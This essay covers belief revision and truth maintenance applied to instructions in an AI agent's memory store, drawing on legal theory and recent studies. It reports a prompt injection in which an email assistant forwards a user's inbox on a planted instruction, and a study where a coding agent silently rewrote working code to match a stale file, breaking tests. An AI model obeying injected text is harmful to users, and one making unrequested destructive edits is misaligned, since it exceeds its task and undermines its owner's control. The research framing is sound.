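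De Kleer thought such cases rare and considered the system practical even with 1,000 assumptions. Small nogoods rule out many environments at once, and he argued that a problem is unlikely to force the program through all the others unless someone deliberately builds it to do so or it really has that many solutions. The approvals example does have that many, since each of the 1,024 combinations is a legitimate way to get the release approved. Seven years later, Forbus and de Kleer warned that labels can grow exponentially and advised programmers to introduce as few assumptions as possible. That advice is hard to follow in an agent's memory store, where somebody might withdraw almost any record.

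They compare the two designs mainly by when the program does its work. A justification-based system like Doyle's relabels each time an assumption changes, while an assumption-based one like de Kleer's does more of the work in advance. If assumptions seldom change, Doyle's design takes less computation. It is probably the better fit for the release agent, which has one current situation and a handful of changes in 26 days. De Kleer's design better suits an agent that has to compare many possible situations, as in fault diagnosis, the kind of work he developed it for.

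### What someone else has to get right

Both systems rely on the problem solver to supply every justification, and they treat the sentences in it as meaningless symbols. *Problem Solving and Truth Maintenance Systems*, a set of Temple University course notes, treats a sentence and its negation as two unrelated nodes. Both can be "in" (believed) until someone adds a justification leading from the pair to a contradiction.

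De Kleer also insists that two statements of the same thing must share one node, and leaves it to the problem solver to recognise them. Programs that reasoned about circuits could do this with good indexing, but it is much harder for an agent that reads messages from colleagues. The technician is unlikely to write "backup works again". He may write that he has sorted out the snapshots in Frankfurt, and unless the language model connects this with the node on the out-list, the ban stays in force under either encoding.

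Out-lists can also form loops. Suppose that a permission to deploy holds unless a deployment is already on the schedule, and that the agent schedules a deployment whenever it has permission:

```
{}           \\ {scheduled} ⊢ permission
{permission} \\ {}          ⊢ scheduled
```

If "permission" is in, "scheduled" comes in and "permission" must go out. Then "scheduled" goes out and "permission" comes back in. No labelling satisfies both lines, and a carelessly written program will switch back and forth forever. The rule is reasonable, since someone probably wrote it to prevent two deployments at once. The fault is in the encoding, which doesn't represent the order of events.

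Other loops have more than one acceptable labelling. If Ana approves deployments unless Ben does, and Ben approves them unless Ana does, then either record can be in while the other is out. Doyle calls an acceptable labelling an admissible extension, and he notes that a set of justifications can have none, one or several. He also proved that no admissible extension contains another, so an agent can't simply choose the one with fewer permissions in it. Doyle wanted the program to move to the labelling that differs least from the previous one, but in 1983 he didn't know how to compute this efficiently, and his program only approximated it.

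A stable labelling can still be wrong about the world. If the technician repaired a different server's backup, the system still labels "backup is broken" as "out". Doyle's system ensures that every belief labelled "in" has an acceptable justification, given the justifications on file. He stresses that it does not even keep beliefs logically consistent in any important sense.

### Leaving the bookkeeping to the language model

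A language model might not need this machinery if it could read the reasons in its notes and work out what still follows. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested whether models can do this in a short conversation. It used ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with 4 to 32 billion parameters each.

In the simplest task, the model must choose from three scored candidates, picking the one who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. The model is told that B has priority and chooses B. The next message withdraws that statement and repeats the question. In half of the cases B also has the highest score, so the answer should stay the same, while in the other half someone else scores higher and the answer should change. The original evidence remains in the context window throughout.

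Every model got every first answer right. After the withdrawal, the models were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. Park and colleagues found the same weakness in two logic tests, FOLIO and ProofWriter. They did not find it in bAbI, a test in which the model works out where a person is from reports of movements, some of which the experimenters withdraw.

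| Task | Right before the withdrawal | Right after, answer should stay | Right after, answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |

The high scores in the last column overstate the models' ability. In FOLIO the changed answer is always "Unknown", so a model that answered "Unknown" after every withdrawal would score 100% in that column and 0% in the one before it. The equivalent shortcut in the priority task is never to pick the candidate who has just lost priority. Qwen3-14B came close to this pattern, scoring 100% when the answer should change and 17.1% when it should stay. Model size doesn't explain this, since the smaller Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B kept the right answer more often (29.2% and 91.1%).

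Two earlier benchmarks, ReviseQA and DeltaLogic, couldn't have detected this error. According to Park and colleagues, both benchmarks remove premises only when doing so changes the correct answer, so a model that always gives up its conclusion would appear to revise well.

For the release agent, the priority task is like having two bans on deploying to the EU server. The backup works again, so one reason not to deploy is gone, but the legal department's ban still applies. A model that drops a conclusion when it loses one of the reasons for it would deploy.

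Writing a short explanation before answering raised accuracy in the priority task from 46.7% to 74.5% when the answer should stay, though one case in four was still wrong. Some of the explanations excluded the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the other two. Explicit instructions helped much less. For example, Park and colleagues told five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence and keep the earlier answer if it still had support. This improved their direct answers by an average of 3.2 percentage points when the answer should stay, compared with 1.4 points for a general request to be careful. Telling an agent in its instruction file to reconsider its notes sensibly is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

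Training worked far better. After fine-tuning on the priority task, the five models kept the right answer in about 99% of cases on that task, but they gained only 2 to 6 points on the other three. They may have learned the pattern of one puzzle more than the habit of checking what remains. All ten models are small by the standards of late 2026, and larger ones may do better, especially if they reason at length before answering. Results on short puzzles also may not carry over to a memory store with weeks of notes in it.

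Park and colleagues suggest that external memory and symbolic reasoning could help by making dependencies explicit, and some agent memories now store links between records for this purpose. Ordinary code that checks a label like {{order, broken}, {legal}} will still find the second environment when the first one fails. But the language model would first have to record the legal department's ban as a separate justification, and the experiment didn't test how reliably models do that.

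## Choosing what to give up when instructions conflict: belief revision

Truth maintenance can trace a conflict back to the records that caused it, but it doesn't determine which of them to drop. Belief revision is the theory of that choice, and it grew partly out of a problem about law. A parliament may want to repeal a norm that follows only from several regulations together. It then has to remove at least one of those regulations, and it usually has a choice of which to remove.

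Each way of removing just enough regulations to resolve a conflict leaves a different remainder of the code. Alchourrón and Makinson (1981), in *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*, showed that an ordering of the individual regulations yields a ranking of these remainders, which can pick out one of them.

The two then joined Peter Gärdenfors, a philosopher who had worked on conditional sentences. Their 1985 paper turned the study of legal codes into a general theory of belief change, called AGM after their initials. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), AGM and its descendants still form the core of the field. Most of this work concerns beliefs, so applying it to an agent's instructions returns it to its original subject, rules.

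### Three operations and their rules

AGM models an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences. Cn(K) is everything that follows logically from K, and AGM assumes K already contains all of it, so K = Cn(K). No real agent has worked out every consequence of its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi took K to be what an agent has committed itself to believing, whether or not it realizes it.

The belief set K can change in three ways. Expansion, written K + p, adds the sentence p and whatever follows from it, and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, gives up p without adopting its opposite. Revision, K * p, adds p and gives up enough old beliefs to keep the set consistent. *Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision* (Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues, 2021) gives a legal counterpart for each. Expansion corresponds to adding a new norm to a code, contraction to repealing a norm, and revision to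 amending the code so that a new norm fits.

AGM then lists postulates, the conditions that a rational contraction or revision should meet.

| Postulate | In words | Contraction | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | The result contains all its own consequences | K÷p = Cn(K÷p) | K*p = Cn(K*p) |
| Success | Contraction removes p, and revision adds it | p ∉ K÷p, unless p is a logical truth | p ∈ K*p |
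| Inclusion | Nothing unrelated to p comes in | K÷p ⊆ K | K*p ⊆ K+p |
| Vacuity | Without a conflict, nothing goes | If p ∉ K, K÷p = K | If ¬p ∉ K, K*p = K+p |
| Extensionality | The wording of p makes no difference | If p and q are equivalent, K÷p = K÷q | If p and q are equivalent, K*p = K*q |
| Consistency | A consistent p gives a consistent result | – | K*p is consistent if p is |
| Recovery | Putting p back restores everything | K ⊆ (K÷p)+p | – |

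The Levi identity connects the two operations:

```
K * p  =  (K ÷ ¬p) + p
```

To adopt p, the agent first stops believing the opposite of p, a step called contraction, and then adds p. Adding p is mechanical, so all the difficult choices are in the contraction.

An agent can satisfy every revision postulate in the table and still give up too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an operation that meets them all but, whenever p contradicts anything in K, discards all of K and keeps only p and its consequences. A release agent built on this operation could lose the Friday instruction and the security check because of a conflict about one server.

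### Remainders and rankings

To contract K by p without losing too much, AGM uses the largest parts of K that don't imply p, called remainders. Adding any other sentence of K to a remainder would make it imply p. K⊥p is the set of all remainders.

An agent could pick one remainder and keep all of it, which researchers call maxichoice contraction. It could also keep only what all the remainders have in common, known as full meet contraction. The main construction in AGM lies between these extremes. In partial meet contraction, a selection function γ picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps what they share:

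```
K ÷ p  =  ⋂ γ(K⊥p)
```

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that an operation satisfies the six contraction postulates exactly when it is a partial meet contraction. The theorem holds for any selection function, even one whose choices follow no consistent pattern.

Gärdenfors proposed a more orderly method. Entrenchment is an ordering of beliefs by how reluctantly the agent gives them up, and he ranked beliefs by how useful they are for explanation and inquiry. A law of nature, for example, generally ranks above a single observation. If p < q means that p is less entrenched than q, the rule for contraction is:

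```
q ∈ K ÷ p   if and only if   q ∈ K, and either p < (p ∨ q) or p is a logical truth
```

When giving up p, the agent keeps q if it holds "p or q" more firmly than p alone, which roughly means that it has some support for q that doesn't depend on p. If p implies q, the ordering must make q at least as entrenched as p, since an agent can't give up q and keep p. This method gives exactly the same contractions as partial meet with a well-behaved ranking of remainders, the idea from 1981.

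AGM does not supply the ranking, and Almeida and Casals (2026) note in their survey of the field, *From Doyle to AGM*, that it offers little guidance on obtaining one from users, data or experts. They also point out that exact revision is co-NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. For an agent weighing a handful of rules about deployments, the missing ranking is a more serious problem than the running time.

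### The order of day 26

On day 3 the owner banned deployments to the EU server, and on day 26 he said "deploy to every server". The theory is easier to apply if we call the computer "the EU machine", so that "the EU machine is a server" is a separate fact, and treat each order as a statement of what the agent is to do. Partial meet contraction works on any set of sentences, so the calculation can use only the two relevant records.

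```
e    the EU machine is a server
n    the agent does not deploy to the EU machine
a    the agent deploys to every server

a and e together imply that the agent deploys to the EU machine, which contradicts n.
So e and n together imply ¬a.

{e, n} ⊥ ¬a  =  { {e}, {n} }
```

By the Levi identity, the agent must give up ¬a before adding a. Neither record alone implies ¬a. If the EU machine is a server and there is no ban, the agent can deploy everywhere. If there is a ban but the machine isn't a server, "every server" doesn't include that machine. The two remainders are therefore {e} and {n}.

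If the agent keeps {e} and adds a, it believes that the EU machine is a server and that it must deploy to every server, so the ban is gone. If it keeps {n} instead, it has the ban and the new order, which together imply that the EU machine is not a server. The remainders share nothing, so if the agent keeps only what they share, it has the new order but no view on the ban or on whether the EU machine is a server.

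Concluding that the machine isn't a server is absurd, because an order about deployments is no evidence about hardware. It would also have other bad effects, such as exempting the machine from a rule to scan every server for viruses. Any reasonable ranking puts e above n, so AGM revision removes the ban. If the agent keeps e, it must drop n however it ranks the old records, because the success postulate requires the result to include a, and a and e together contradict n.

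A person might instead take the owner to mean the ban as an exception to the order, so that both remain in force. For example, a manager who tells everyone to come to a meeting doesn't mean to call in the colleague on sick leave.

Lawyers face the same kind of conflict. *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a legal code in which one rule makes Brasília the capital of Brazil and another requires the federal administration to sit in the capital. A new rule then places the administration in Rio de Janeiro. The new rule is consistent with either old rule alone but contradicts the two together. The legislature may have meant to keep Brasília as the capital and drop the requirement, to keep the requirement and drop Brasília as the capital, or to drop both. Critics object that AGM leaves such results open. Maranhão and colleagues reply that the law itself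 leaves them open, and that a model should show the alternatives. An agent that can send a message has a reason to ask when it has two remainders and no good way to rank them.

### Must the new order always win?

The success postulate gives priority to whatever arrived last. Tamargo and colleagues consider this reasonable for a new norm but not for beliefs. A parliament makes a norm valid by enacting it, whereas someone who hears an implausible report may refuse to believe it.

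The owner's order resembles a norm, since his word gives it force. But the agent receives a sentence and has to work out what he meant. The Success postulate is a sound rule for the order he meant, but it can be too strong when applied to his literal words.

Several operations, known as non-prioritised revision, drop the postulate. In semi-revision, the agent adds the new sentence and then restores consistency by removing whatever has the least value, which may be the new sentence. Any two of e, n and a are consistent with each other, so the agent could keep e and n and reject a, the order, in which case the American servers would get no update.

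Makinson's screened revision, from 1997, protects a core of beliefs. The agent accepts a new sentence if it is consistent with the core, and may then drop only beliefs outside the core. This works badly on day 26. If only the ban is in the core, the agent accepts the order and decides that the EU machine isn't a server. If only the fact that the machine is a server is in the core, the agent accepts the order and drops the ban. If both are in the core, it rejects the whole order.

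Selective revision comes closest to the human reading, because it lets the agent accept part of a message:

```
K ∘ p  =  K * f(p)
```

The function f weakens the message. Here f(a) could be "deploy to every server except the EU machine", which follows from a and is consistent with both e and n. The formula doesn't specify how to find this weaker message. In a release agent, the language model would have to propose it, and the formal theory could only be used to check that it follows from a and is consistent with e and n.

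The agent could also write the exception into the ban. Maranhão's refinement operator replaces a rule with a narrower version that holds except in a specified case, such as "do not deploy to the EU machine, except under the order of day 26". The US Supreme Court used the same technique in *Riley v. California*, when it made the digital content of phones an exception to the power to search property. In similar cases, Brazil's Superior Court of Justice instead decided whether messages stored on a seized phone were communication, which required an interception order, or property, which a search order covered. It chose communication in 2014 and property in 2016.

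The possible outcomes for the release agent differ in more than what happens on day 26:

| What gives way | EU machine | Other servers |
|---|---|---|
| The fact e | Gets no update, and drops out of every rule about servers | Get the update |
| The ban n | Gets the update, and stays open to later ones | Get the update |
| The whole order a | Gets no update | Get no update |
| Part of the order | Gets no update from this order | Get the update |
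| Part of the ban | Gets this update, after which the ban resumes | Get the update |

Narrowing the order is the safest choice while the agent waits for an answer. The agent can still deploy to the EU machine tomorrow, but if it deploys today and the technician was wrong about the backup's repair, it may not be able to undo a failed deployment.

### The later, the higher or the more specific rule

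Lawyers have long used three principles to settle such conflicts, which *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) defines. Under *lex superior*, the norm from the higher source prevails, so a federal law beats a state law. Under *lex posterior*, the later norm prevails. Under *lex specialis*, a norm for specific circumstances prevails over a general one. An agent could use any of these as a simple ranking, but they can give opposite answers.

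Maranhão and colleagues describe a new statute that lets companies that run federal roads use the roadsides commercially. An older rule lets electricity companies use roadsides for their power lines. The rules conflict if the road companies may charge for the space and the electricity companies may use it free. The road companies' rule is newer. The electricity companies can argue that theirs is more specific because it covers only one kind of user, but the road companies can reply that their own rule covers only one kind of road.

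In an example from Governatori and colleagues, an immigrant with an Italian father applies to join the Italian army under a 1992 law. The army rejects him under an article of the constitution, which ranks above the law. His lawyer argues that the law should prevail because it deals specifically with foreigners who join the army to gain citizenship. Maranhão and colleagues think rank clearly overrides the other two principles, which would leave the lawyer with a weak case.

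On day 26, rank can't settle the conflict because the owner gave both orders. "Deploy to every server" is the later order, but it is debatable which is more specific, as in the roadside example. The ban covers one machine on every day, while the deployment order covers every machine on one day. An agent that always follows the latest message, or always the narrowest rule, is using a convention the owner may not share.

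Governatori and colleagues use these principles without editing any rule. They work in defeasible logic, in which a rule holds unless a stronger one defeats it:

```
r1:  server(X)      ⇒  deploy(X)
r2:  EU-machine(X)  ⇒  ¬deploy(X)
r2 > r1
```

Both rules stay in the store, and the last line gives the ban priority, so the agent deploys to every server except the EU machine. If the owner later lifts the ban, the order applies to that machine again without anyone rewriting it. Changing the outcome while keeping both rules means changing the priority, and Governatori and colleagues proved that this kind of revision is in general NP-complete. This complexity is unlikely to matter for a store with few conflicts.

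Alchourrón objected to defeasible logics, arguing that when a conclusion fails, someone has really revised a premise, and that the revision should be visible in the premise. Agents also face a practical problem, because a search of the memory store may return r1 without r2 or the priority between them, and the model then gets an order with no sign of an exception. Writing the exception into the order reduces that risk, though someone must remember to remove the exception when the ban ends.

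### Repeal and annulment

Lawyers distinguish ending a rule from cancelling its effects. Repeal normally works *ex nunc*, "from now on". Maranhão and colleagues call the removal of some rules derogation and the replacement of a whole statute abrogation. In both cases, the old rule can still apply to earlier events. Annulment cancels a rule's effects, often because the rule had a defect, such as being issued by someone without authority. If the defect is serious enough, the annulment works *ex tunc*, as though the rule had never been valid.

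AGM contraction treats a permission that was revoked the same way as one that was never valid. K ÷ p removes the permission from the current set in both cases, and AGM doesn't represent time. Suppose the release agent deployed on day 8 under the permission Ana gave it on day 5. If the owner revokes the permission on day 26, the day 8 deployment was still authorised. But if someone forged the message giving Ana her authority, the deployment was never authorised, and somebody may have to reverse it.

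Governatori and Rotolo argued in *Changing Legal Systems* that belief revision couldn't capture abrogation and annulment, so they added time to defeasible logic. Rotolo later softened this claim in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory* (2010), finding that, under some restrictions, ideas from revision theory can model significant aspects of both when applied to a rule-based logic.

Each record needs more than one date. Tamargo and colleagues list four times that matter for a norm: when it enters the legal system, when it is in force, when it can be applied, and when its effects hold. For example, Italy enacted its 2018 budget law on 23 December 2017, and the law came into force on 1 January 2018. One paragraph did not apply until 1 January 2019, while some of the law's tax effects reached back to December 2017.

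Their logic therefore has two timelines, one for when a rule holds and one for the successive versions of the legal system. An agent's store needs both kinds of timeline so that an auditor can review its past actions. The auditor would use what is now known about day 8 to decide whether that day's deployment was authorised, and what the store contained on day 8 to decide whether the agent acted reasonably.

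When norms are stored with the dates they apply, a conflict can often be resolved by shortening one norm's period instead of deleting the norm. Tamargo and colleagues give the example of a norm in effect from 2001 to 2008 and a contradictory one that starts in 2006. Their revision operator keeps the old norm for 2001 to 2005.

### When a narrow permission revives a broad one

Recovery is the most disputed postulate of AGM. If an agent gives up p and then regains it, recovery requires that the agent also regain every other belief it lost by giving up p. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a case where this seems right, in which someone stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, then finds that she does.

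Withdrawn permissions show the danger. Suppose the store holds q, and the owner then withdraws all permission to deploy, which means contracting the store by p. A week later, the owner grants r.

```
p    the agent may deploy to at least one server
q    the agent may deploy to every server            (implies p)
r    the agent may deploy to the test server         (implies p)
```

The contraction has to remove q, because q implies p. But r, the narrow permission for the test server, also implies p. Adding r therefore restores p and, by recovery, also restores q, the broad permission that the owner cancelled.

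This happens because the original set was closed under logical consequence. It contained everything that follows from q, including "if p, then q", which here means that if the agent may deploy somewhere, it may deploy everywhere. Nobody issued that sentence, but recovery requires the contraction to keep it, so when r brings p back, q follows again. The encyclopedia gives a similar example. Someone who believed that George was a mass murderer, and then stopped believing that he was a criminal, can't learn that he is a shoplifter without concluding again that he is a mass murderer.

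A belief base avoids this because it contains only the sentences that the agent holds in their own right, without all their consequences. If the base contains only q, contracting by p removes q and leaves the base empty. Adding r then gives permission for the test server only. A memory store is much more like a base than a closed set, since it contains what people said and what the agent chose to write down.

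Another advantage of bases is that they record which beliefs an agent holds independently and which it derives from others. Suppose one agent's store contains "publish on release day" and "release day is Friday". A second agent's store contains both of these and a separate note, "publish on Friday", which the agent wrote when it condensed its files. For now, the two stores require the same actions. If the owner moves release day to Thursday, the first agent publishes on Thursday, while the second may publish on both days. Maranhão and colleagues observe that two legal codes can likewise impose identical duties but differ after the same amendment. An agent therefore makes its store harder to revise when it saves its own conclusions as if they were instructions.

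Giving up recovery makes little difference to revision, because the Levi identity produces the same class of revisions without it. For contraction on closed sets, however, the Stanford Encyclopedia describes finding a plausible replacement as an open problem. One candidate, severe withdrawal, makes unrelated beliefs affect each other. If a scholar could give up her belief about where her car is and still believe that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, she couldn't give up the belief about Shakespeare without also losing the one about her car. Maranhão and colleagues also report that, in some logics of rules, the first five contraction postulates, including recovery, can't all hold.

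Sometimes people do want recovery. If the owner says "you can deploy again", he has literally said only p, but he probably means to restore the whole earlier permission. An agent can handle this if it keeps q on file, marked as retired, and can tell from the message whether he is reinstating the old permission or granting a smaller one.

### Corrections, changes and a second change of mind

A new fact can conflict with an old one because the old one was wrong or because the world has changed. Researchers call correcting the error "revision", in a narrower sense of the word, and recording the change "update". Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon explained in 1991 why the two need different logics.

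In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, an agent knows that there is either a book or a magazine on a table, but not both. If someone tells it that the object is a book, it should conclude that there is no magazine. It should not conclude this if someone tells it that a book has since been put on the table, because the magazine may already have been there. Attaching a time to each statement distinguishes the two cases. "Either a book or a magazine, at time 1" rules out the magazine when combined with "a book, at time 1", but not when combined with "a book, at time 2".

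The news on day 20 that someone has repaired the backup calls for an update, as any stale record does. The ban made sense for 17 days, and the agent's notes from that period remain correct. If the technician had instead reported that the backup was never broken, the agent would need to make a revision, which means doubting the failure report and anything else it had concluded from it. The wrong note about the building in *Pokémon Red* also needed a revision.

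AGM is also silent about repeated change. It describes one step from K to K * p but not what happens to the ranking of beliefs, which the agent needs for its next step. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four further postulates in 1997. In each, p arrives first and q second:

```
DP1   If q implies p,    then (K*p)*q = K*q
DP2   If q implies ¬p,   then (K*p)*q = K*q
DP3   If K*q implies p,  then (K*p)*q implies p
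DP4   If K*q does not imply ¬p,  then (K*p)*q does not imply ¬p
```

Under DP1, a more specific message makes an earlier, vaguer one redundant. Under DP2, a message that contradicts the previous one cancels all its effects. DP3 and DP4 ensure that learning p before q never leaves p less credible than learning q alone would.

DP2 matters when an issuer changes his mind twice. Suppose the release agent has read "deploy to every server" as ending the ban, so it now holds e and a. Before it starts, the owner writes "no, not to every server". If the agent revises only what it currently holds, it ends up with e and ¬a. Some server must be left out, but the agent has lost the record of which one. DP2 requires the result the agent would have reached if it had never received the cancelled order. The original records already implied ¬a, so revising them by ¬a changes nothing, and the ban on the EU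 machine is back.

To do this, the agent must still have the ban and its place in the ranking. This is a reason to mark a revoked record as invalid but keep it in the store (soft revocation) rather than delete it.

But DP2 can also undo too much. Suppose the owner uses one sentence to order the agent to deploy to the American server and the test server, and then writes "not the American one". The second message contradicts the order when it is treated as a single statement, so DP2 cancels all of it, including the test deployment. Storing the order as two records avoids this, because the second message contradicts only one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports wide disagreement about how the ranking should change after each step, so an agent's designer can't just adopt a standard solution.

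### When the reason for a rule is lost

Truth maintenance and AGM differ on whether an agent should keep the reasons for its beliefs. Doyle (1992), in *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision*, describes the foundations approach, in which an agent holds a belief if and only if it has a satisfactory reason for it. In the coherence approach, a belief's origin doesn't matter, and the agent gives the belief up only when a conflict with its other beliefs or a deliberate withdrawal requires it. Gärdenfors (2011), in *The dynamics of belief systems*, treats the choice between the two as one of the philosophical problems that must be solved before computers can handle changing beliefs.

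Researchers have often linked belief bases with foundations theories and logically closed sets with coherence theories, but the Stanford Encyclopedia advises against equating them. If someone believes that Paris is the capital of France, their closed set also contains "either Paris or Rome is the capital of France", and no coherence theorist would claim that this sentence helps to justify anything. A base can contain a rule with no recorded reason for it.

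The dispute matters in practice when compaction shortens "stay off the EU server, because its backup is broken" to "stay off the EU server". On a strict foundations view, an agent drops any rule that has no reason behind it, so an agent that kept condensing its notes would gradually lose its constraints. On a coherence view, the agent keeps the rule until something conflicts with it. It remains careful, but if it learns that the backup has been repaired, it can no longer connect that news with the ban.

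If the agent has lost the owner's reason for the ban but still has a record that he ordered it, both approaches keep the ban, because the order is itself a reason to obey. If the agent has also lost the record of who gave the order, the foundations approach drops the ban, while the coherence approach keeps it, even though anyone may have issued it.

Language models seem to follow neither theory consistently. When Park and colleagues withdrew one reason for a correct answer and left another in place, small models kept the answer in fewer than half of the priority task's cases. They should have kept it under the foundations approach because one reason remained, and under the coherence approach because nothing contradicted it.

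Park and colleagues also tested what the models relied on for their second answer. At the last token of the prompt, they blocked the model's attention (its mechanism for drawing on earlier text) to either the original evidence or its first answer. In the priority task, when the answer should stay the same, blocking the evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, while blocking the first answer changed it by less than one point. The models therefore seem to have consulted their reasons more than they held on to a belief. However, the other three tasks showed no consistent difference, and Park and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions from the comparison.

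Neither approach suits every record in a memory store. Wrongly dropping a ban usually does more harm than wrongly dropping a permission. A permission with no traceable grounds should therefore lapse, as the foundations approach requires, while a ban with none should stay, as the coherence approach allows. The agent should then ask someone about the ban instead of waiting for a conflict. Nothing in Illingworth's files ever contradicted his rule about peer review, so a program that waited for a contradiction would have kept the rule indefinitely.

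## Who may retire an instruction

On day 20 a technician mentioned that someone had repaired the EU server's backup. Suppose he had added "so you can deploy there again". His report is evidence that the backup works, and he is probably the best person to give it. But the decision to allow deployments again belongs to the owner, who banned them. Being sure that the backup works doesn't entitle the technician to lift the ban, and the owner can lift it in one message even if he is wrong about the backup.

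A memory store can separate evidence from authority by recording how each message arrived. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes a system that gives every record a trust level when the agent writes it. Messages from users rank above web pages, tool output, and notes from other agents. A writer may give its own note a lower level than the note qualifies for, but never a higher one. The level doesn't measure accuracy, so ordinary software can assign it without working out who is right.

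### The instruction hierarchy

Developers also train language models to rank their inputs. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the need for this with an email assistant that a user asks to read out his latest message. The message contains a line telling the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the assistant does so. This is a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model was only supposed to read. The paper compares a model that doesn't rank its inputs to a computer that runs every program with full access to the machine.

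Their remedy is the instruction hierarchy, a ranking of messages by where they come from. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give the order OpenAI now uses:

```
system  ≻  developer  ≻  user  ≻  tool
```

System messages come from the company that provides the model, developer messages from whoever builds an application on it, and user messages from the person using the application. Tool messages contain whatever comes back when the model opens a file, runs a program or searches the web. Guo and colleagues define how to combine them. B(0) is the set of all possible responses, and C(i) is the set of responses that the i-th role's instructions allow, counting from the top:

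```
B(i)  =  B(i−1) ∩ C(i)     if at least one response is left
B(i)  =  B(i−1)            otherwise
```

The model goes down the ranking and lets each role narrow the set of acceptable responses. If a role's instructions would leave no acceptable response, the model ignores them. A lower role can therefore add restrictions but not remove one that a higher role imposed, as under *lex superior*. If the owner bans deployments in a user message, a statement on a web page that the ban is over has no effect.

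Wallace and colleagues trained this behaviour by rewarding the model for following lower-ranking instructions that were compatible with the higher-ranking ones. When an instruction was incompatible, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen it. They treated every instruction found in web results as incompatible. Guo and colleagues later trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts that another model repeatedly rewrote to make them harder. Across 16 benchmarks, the share of conflicts in which the model obeyed the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%.

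Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, a later message supersedes an earlier one at the same level of authority if it contradicts it, overrides it or makes it irrelevant. When it's unclear whether a user has changed the subject, the model should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still applies. However, only the original user or developer can approve a change to the limits on what an agent may do on its own.

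OpenAI's instruction hierarchy ranks instructions by the channel they arrive through, but an agent's memory can hold instructions from several people. If the owner, Ana and the technician all write to the release agent in one chat, all three are "user", and the technician's go-ahead would supersede the owner's ban. If the owner emails the ban and the agent opens it with a mail tool, it arrives as tool output, which has no authority by default. The same happens if the agent saves the ban in a file and reads it back a week later. OpenAI lets higher-ranking instructions delegate authority to such text, and expects a coding agent to follow instruction files like AGENTS.md because its user presumably wants that. An agent that works for several people needs a similar way to give its notes authority, and each note needs to name the person who issued the instruction.

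### An outdated file against working code

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested what agents do when an authoritative instruction file conflicts with the evidence. They built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests and a request for a new feature. Adding the feature required four or five choices between two conventions, such as reporting progress with the simple `print` command or with Python's logging system. For each choice, the existing code consistently followed one convention and the instruction file specified the other. There were 16 kinds of choice, and for each kind the two conventions switched roles in some projects, so a model's preference for one convention couldn't explain the results.

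The experiment ran Claude Code on the model Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, on GPT-6 Sol. Each agent did every project twice under each of two conditions, for 320 runs in total. In one condition, Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file telling the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when documentation and code disagree, and to report each inconsistency it found.

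| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the stale file, without the sentence | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Choices that followed the code, without the sentence | 7.5% | 0.8% |
| Choices that followed the code, with the sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Replies that named the conflict, without the sentence | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code, without the sentence | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |

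Without the sentence, 90.1% of all choices followed the stale file. Claude Code almost always told the user about the conflict, but it described the existing code as violating the file and wrote new code to match the file. Codex CLI usually followed the file without comment. In 20 of its 80 runs, it also rewrote the existing code to match, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs. With the sentence, the share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4% across both agents. Neither agent rewrote existing code, every run passed its tests, and every reply reported the conflicts the agent had found.

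Xu and Wu attribute the agents' behaviour to the instruction hierarchy, because the file reaches the model in a user message, whereas the code arrives as tool output when the agent opens it. Claude Code's added statement that the file's instructions override default behaviour can't be the main cause, because Codex CLI adds no such statement and followed the file more often. The hierarchy explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, since a human contractor might also put a written request above a pattern in old code. Delivering the same file as tool output would have tested the explanation more directly.

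It is surprising that Xu and Wu's one sentence was enough. *IHEval* (2025) gave models a general reminder to follow the hierarchy, and their performance didn't noticeably improve. Park and colleagues also got little from telling models to judge by the remaining evidence. But those models were older or smaller, and Xu and Wu's sentence specifies which side prevails in one particular conflict, so the model has much less to work out.

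Correcting the files would be better than working around them, but people seldom correct them. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories (shared project folders with their history), in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed since they were first saved. In another survey, 23.0% of 356 public repositories had instruction files referring to code that no longer existed. Well-staffed projects have the same problem for shorter periods. At Supabase, a database company, a file for agents still listed the dashboard's version as React 18 for 13 days after the team had moved it to React 19.

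### Rules and descriptions

Xu and Wu distinguish rules from descriptions in an instruction file. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, while "We use print for progress messages" is a description, which the agent can check by reading the code. But developers usually write descriptions as commands, such as "use print", so they look like rules.

A mismatch with the project means different things for a rule and a description. The line about `print` describes the code, so it is wrong if the code doesn't match it. If nobody has run the tests for three weeks, people have been breaking the rule to run them, but the rule still stands. Inspecting the project can't show that the rule has ended, because the rule isn't a claim about the project.

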